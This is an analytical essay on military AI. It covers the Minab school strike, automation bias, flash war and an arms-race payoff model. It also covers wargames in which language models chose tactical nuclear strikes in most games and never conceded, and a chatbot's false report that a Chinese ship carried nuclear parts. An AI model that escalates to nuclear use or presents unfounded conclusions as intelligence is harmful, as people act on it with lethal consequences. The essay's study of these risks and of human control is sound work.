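On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most counts of the dead are between 150 and 175, and most of the victims were children. President Trump blamed Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

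The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it gained a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. These changes were visible in public satellite images. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used those data to set the coordinates without checking them against recent images.

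Accounts of AI's part in this differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was human error and that new technology was unlikely to be to blame. The RUSI analysts agreed that people were at fault, but thought AI tools had almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in July, when members of Congress demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

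In September Bloomberg described an unreleased internal review. As Erfan (2026) relays it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The headline overstates this finding, because AI was one cause among several. The September account reflects six more months of inquiry than the March one, but it is second-hand and nobody outside the Pentagon can check it.

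The two accounts are compatible. If a database lists a school as a barracks, software can pass the mistake on, and an officer who trusts the software may not check for himself. Minab belongs in the box of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table for clear goals and bad data, where their own example was a targeting error. It also shows a drawback of preparing targets early. A review done years before a strike gives people plenty of time to think, but the building can change in the meantime.

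The strike also weakens the case for speed. The target was a building, so it could not drive away while an officer checked it, as a mobile missile launcher might. Taking another half-hour to study a recent photograph would have done the campaign almost no harm.

### When approval becomes a formality

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approving targets could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust what a machine tells them, which psychologists call automation bias. Johnson cites research in which people deferred to machines more as stress and time pressure increased. Lacey mentions a report that Israeli commanders early in the Gaza war had only 20 seconds to decide on targets from a system called Lavender.

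The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that a reviewer who repeats all of the machine's work uses up the time the machine saved, while one who doesn't repeat it slows the force down without making it safer.

The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A person could not search every image of southern Iran for military buildings in a day, but could look at one building on the list and notice a painted sports field. The reviewer needs an independent source, such as a new photograph, and the authority to reject a target. A reviewer who sees only the database label gains nothing from having 29 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

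For the Iran campaign as a whole, the charge that reviewers merely rubber-stamped targets remains plausible but unproven. The RUSI analysts write that the degree of human oversight is still unclear, and the Pentagon has not published the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected. If that share were close to zero, the war would be much closer to the strict definition of hyperwar than the official description suggests. Husain would also find it harder to hold the approving officer accountable, since that officer would have decided very little.

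### Fast bombing and its results

Arquilla has a more basic objection to the idea that the faster side wins. In his view, American strategic bombing has rarely won a war by itself, and AI did not change this in Iran. He cites Korea, which ended in a draw, and North Vietnam, where the US Air Force dropped more bombs than fell on Nazi Germany and the United States still lost. He writes that the attacks on Iran clearly failed to make its government submit. He had already argued this during the war, in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026).

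He objects to the Air Force using AI to speed up a strategy that does not work, but not to military AI in general. He praises Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to their operator, and he expects autonomous aircraft to fly beside human pilots. A contributor to Small Wars Journal views the bombing a little more favourably and thinks further strikes could still weaken Iran and give Washington leverage, but only with a credible plan for turning military damage into a political result.

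Lindsay's 2024 paper suggests one reason damage may not lead to surrender. A threat works partly by showing what a country is willing to suffer. Machines don't suffer, so an enemy they attack may conclude that the other side cannot bear losses of its own, and decide to hold out or strike at civilians. Lindsay cites research finding that militants in Pakistan attacked civilians more often after drone strikes.

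The war in Iran was a one-sided test, since the American decision cycle was far faster than the Iranian one. Iran's forces took enormous damage, but its government did not give in. This counts against the claim that the faster side wins, unless winning means only winning the exchange of fire. American officers formally stayed in the loop throughout and still struck at a pace that few commanders had ever matched. But Iran had no comparable system, so it could not put them under the pressure that Husain and Lacey have in mind.

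## Flash war, the arms race and loss of human control

Iran could not fight at American speed. If both sides were equally automated, however, each could push the other to react faster, and their leaders might then be unable to stop the war. Michael Klare, who later described Maven's part in the Iran campaign, raised this problem in December 2018, seventeen months after "On Hyperwar".

Klare (2018), in *Alexa, Send Nukes*, quotes Allen and Husain's description of hyperwar and objects that wartime leaders set goals but also control the pace of the fighting, sometimes halting it to avoid heavier losses or a humanitarian disaster. Klare doubts that machines could assess the social and political context well enough to decide when to stop fighting.

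He also describes how such a war could turn nuclear. AI surveillance combined with hypersonic missiles might find and destroy the mobile launchers that a country needs to answer a nuclear attack. A government that feared losing them could fire first, or hand the launch decision to machines because it expected to lose control of events. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens without either side's leaders intending it.

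Klare claims that machines may judge badly when to stop, and that they may leave people no time to step in. Better AI might have better judgement, but it would probably also be faster, which would leave people even less time.

Paul Scharre shares much of this worry, although he contributed to Husain and Allen's 2018 book. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that people can follow vague orders, such as an order to defend themselves without starting a war. He was not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do.

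Scharre's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model could also reason about the stakes and the number of missiles. Her objection is fair, since Scharre's argument works best against older software that can only follow fixed rules.

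### The battlefield singularity

Some Chinese military writers expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat outpaces human decision-making. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Army Command College, who wrote that people "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Scharre regards hyperwar as an American name for a similar development, although strictly the singularity is the threshold and hyperwar is the kind of war that follows it.

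Scharre expects swarms to bring armies closer to that threshold. Each level of an army usually combines three to five smaller units, because a commander cannot direct a hundred subordinates at once. Software could coordinate thousands of drones without those levels, and an enemy might have to copy the method to survive. People would set the swarm's goals and watch. They might still choose whether to start a war but lose the ability to limit it or end it when they wanted.

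In the book, Scharre calls this unlikely in the near or even medium term. AI has improved a lot since 2023, but the change he describes also requires huge numbers of cooperating drones. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the drones in Ukraine still had remote pilots and did not work together.

### From flash crash to flash war

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 600 of them in five minutes, then regained most of those 600 within twenty minutes. American regulators traced the crash to an investment fund that was using a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed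 traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed fake orders.

None of these programs had to malfunction for prices to collapse, because each reacted to the others in a way its owner had not foreseen. A flash war would start or widen in the same way, through automated systems reacting to each other before people could intervene. In a 2017 article in the journal *Survival*, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagined two hostile swarms close together, each programmed to react within seconds, and one of them mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Neither country could test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because it would not have access to the other's software.

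Automated systems could escalate a conflict before leaders have time to intervene. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two automated coastal defences face each other across a strait, and each answers any hostile act with a slightly more severe one two seconds later. The first step is locking a radar onto a target, and the tenth is launching missiles at an air base. The exchange reaches the tenth step in 20 seconds. If the leaders on each side need five minutes to confer, they will decide 280 seconds after the launch. The systems would have to wait 30 seconds between steps for the leaders to decide in time.

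One side could also require a person's approval at the fourth step. If each system acts only in response to the other, the exchange then stops after six seconds, even though the other side has no such rule. But waiting puts the first side in danger if the enemy's attack is real.

The comparison with markets fails because traders share an authority that can stop trading and cancel trades afterwards. In 2010 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Scharre points out that nobody can call a timeout in a war, and a missile strike cannot be cancelled afterwards.

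Second, weapons take time to move. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 450 kilometres in five minutes, so even a hypersonic weapon might still be in the air when the leaders in the example finished talking, but they probably couldn't call it back. Cyber attacks have no such delay once the attacker is inside a network, though getting in can take months. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, in electronic jamming and between forces that are already very close to each other.

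### The arms race as a choice

The danger of machine-speed war gives both sides a reason to keep people in charge, but each may fear that its rival will automate to act faster. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked what America should do if its rivals' machines made worse decisions, but faster. Scharre calls the likely result an arms race in speed. Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" analyses the same pressure and stresses how little one side can know about the other's programming.

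A simple model shows when the arms race occurs. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep or remove human approval for attacks. Let *s* be the amount that the faster side gains and the slower side loses. Each automated force adds *r* to both sides' expected losses from accidental war, whichever side causes it.

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −*s* − *r*; B: *s* − *r* |
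| **A removes approval** | A: *s* − *r*; B: −*s* − *r* | A: −2*r*; B: −2*r* |

If B keeps approval, A gains by removing it only if *s* is larger than *r*. If B removes approval, A gets −2*r* by removing it too and −*s* − *r* by keeping it, so removing it is again better only if *s* is larger than *r*. When speed matters more than the risk of accidents, both sides therefore remove approval and end up with −2*r*, although both would have preferred the zero they started with. When speed matters less, both keep approval and there is no race.

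The size of *s* varies with the task. It is large for a warship under missile attack, and it was close to zero for the fixed buildings that American forces bombed in Iran. The pressure to remove people is therefore much stronger for some decisions than for others.

The model also assumes that neither side can see what the other has chosen. If A could quickly detect that B had dropped human approval, and respond before B gained much, B would be choosing between zero and −2*r*, and would keep approval. Inspectors would find that change harder to detect than missiles are to count, because the difference between a weapon that waits for a person and one that doesn't may be a single software setting.

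In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a partial solution in which states would keep a record of the human decision behind each attack and submit a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the record. These checks would expose cheating only after an attack, which may be too late for a side that has already lost the first battle.

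Governments are racing to adopt military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Goes to War* that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. But a country can buy a lot of AI and still require a person to approve each attack, so spending is weak evidence that the race described in the table has begun.

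### Wargames with people and with AI

The research institute RAND tested the idea in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players managed a crisis in East Asia in which the countries involved had autonomous weapons. Some players gave their machines more autonomy to signal resolve, and the machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. The game shows that informed players found the danger plausible, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is, because it was only one game and people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

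Later studies had AI models make the decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the stated intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one and notified only the model whose action it had changed.

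Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had made a severe choice worse. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever used any of the eight kinds of concession the game offered, even when losing.

This supports Klare's doubt about whether machines would stop fighting at the right time. But the game had a winner and a loser, which may have made the models more likely to keep fighting, and no people played it for comparison. Newer models may also behave differently.

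GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines were set in turns, not seconds. Payne notes that they came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were threats, and no model recommended use in more than 1.9 percent of answers.

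The models' inconsistency may be more worrying. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. A commander could not predict what such a system would advise, and an enemy would find it harder still. Neither study tested a flash war, because neither involved automated defences reacting to each other in seconds. The studies are better evidence of what happens when AI advises the people who decide.

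### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN broke the story of a real case of bad AI advice, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ten days later Biddle (2026), taking his facts from CNN, wrote in The Intercept that the incident could have led to human extinction. His article was titled *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard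 intelligence report that looked like any other. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN had four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

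If CNN's account is right, AI caused the error, but machine speed did not cause the near-clash. People decided both to send the aircraft and to call them off, and no Chinese system was reacting to the American one. Keating sees the incident as a textbook case of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford scholar and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that there had always been bad intelligence officers, but that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the data came from. Haste may also have contributed. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned in Global Times of speed taking precedence over checking, though he had no inside knowledge of the case.

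One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but war would also have required China to answer with force and the United States to fight back. Biddle skips several such steps in talking of extinction. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was angry, but there was no fighting.

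The second look worked because boarding a ship takes time to prepare. An automated defence that responded to the false report within two seconds would have left no time for a second look.

### Caution, time and limits

Allen himself was aware of these dangers. In a July 2020 opinion article for CNBC, he and Darrell West, a colleague at Brookings, urged the United States to bring AI into the fight "with caution". Their advice is close to Husain's balance between human and machine control. However, caution takes time, so the advice works only where a short delay will not lose the war.

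Automation can also give leaders more time. Scharre notes that they may have only minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, and that AI could speed up the analysis and make the warning more reliable. Missile defences can also give leaders time, since a leader whose forces have survived an attack is under less pressure to strike back at once. These benefits depend on leaders using the extra time to think, because using it to strike sooner would make the crisis more dangerous.

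The most widely accepted limit concerns nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states but North Korea and Israel have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. China and the United States made a joint statement to this effect in 2024. They probably give up little by promising this, because a country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait and still retaliate, so *s* is small.

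The rule also covers only the final decision to launch. A president could keep sole control of the launch order and still act on a false report written by a chatbot. Keating makes this criticism, and the case of the Chinese ship supports it. A more complete rule would also require someone to check the original evidence before acting on an AI-written warning.

Limits on conventional weapons are harder to agree on. Altmann and Sauer want international rules that keep weapons under human control. Scharre finds a speed limit on war appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it. Requiring approval at one dangerous step, as in the coastal defences example, is a smaller demand, and a country could adopt it alone if it accepted the risk of waiting.

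### Losing control without a takeover

Two simple programs could start a flash war while doing exactly what their owners had told them to do. This differs from the loss of control that writers on AI safety often picture, in which a very capable AI with goals of its own takes over.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which covers both dangers. Control in this sense requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, much like Boyd's. People can lose control because they have too little time to react, even if no AI gains control in their place. In a flash war, leaders still have a goal, such as defending the country without starting a larger war, but they act too late to achieve it.

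The two dangers could also combine. A military that had removed human approval to keep up with its rivals would have fewer ways to stop an AI that pursued its own goals. Scharre expects armies to hand over decisions little by little, each time for a sensible military reason, so there may be no obvious moment to refuse.

Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic missile defence gives up control of each shot to achieve his aim of saving the ship. The loss of control that Klare and Scharre fear occurs when automation leaves a government unable to decide how far the war spreads or when it ends.
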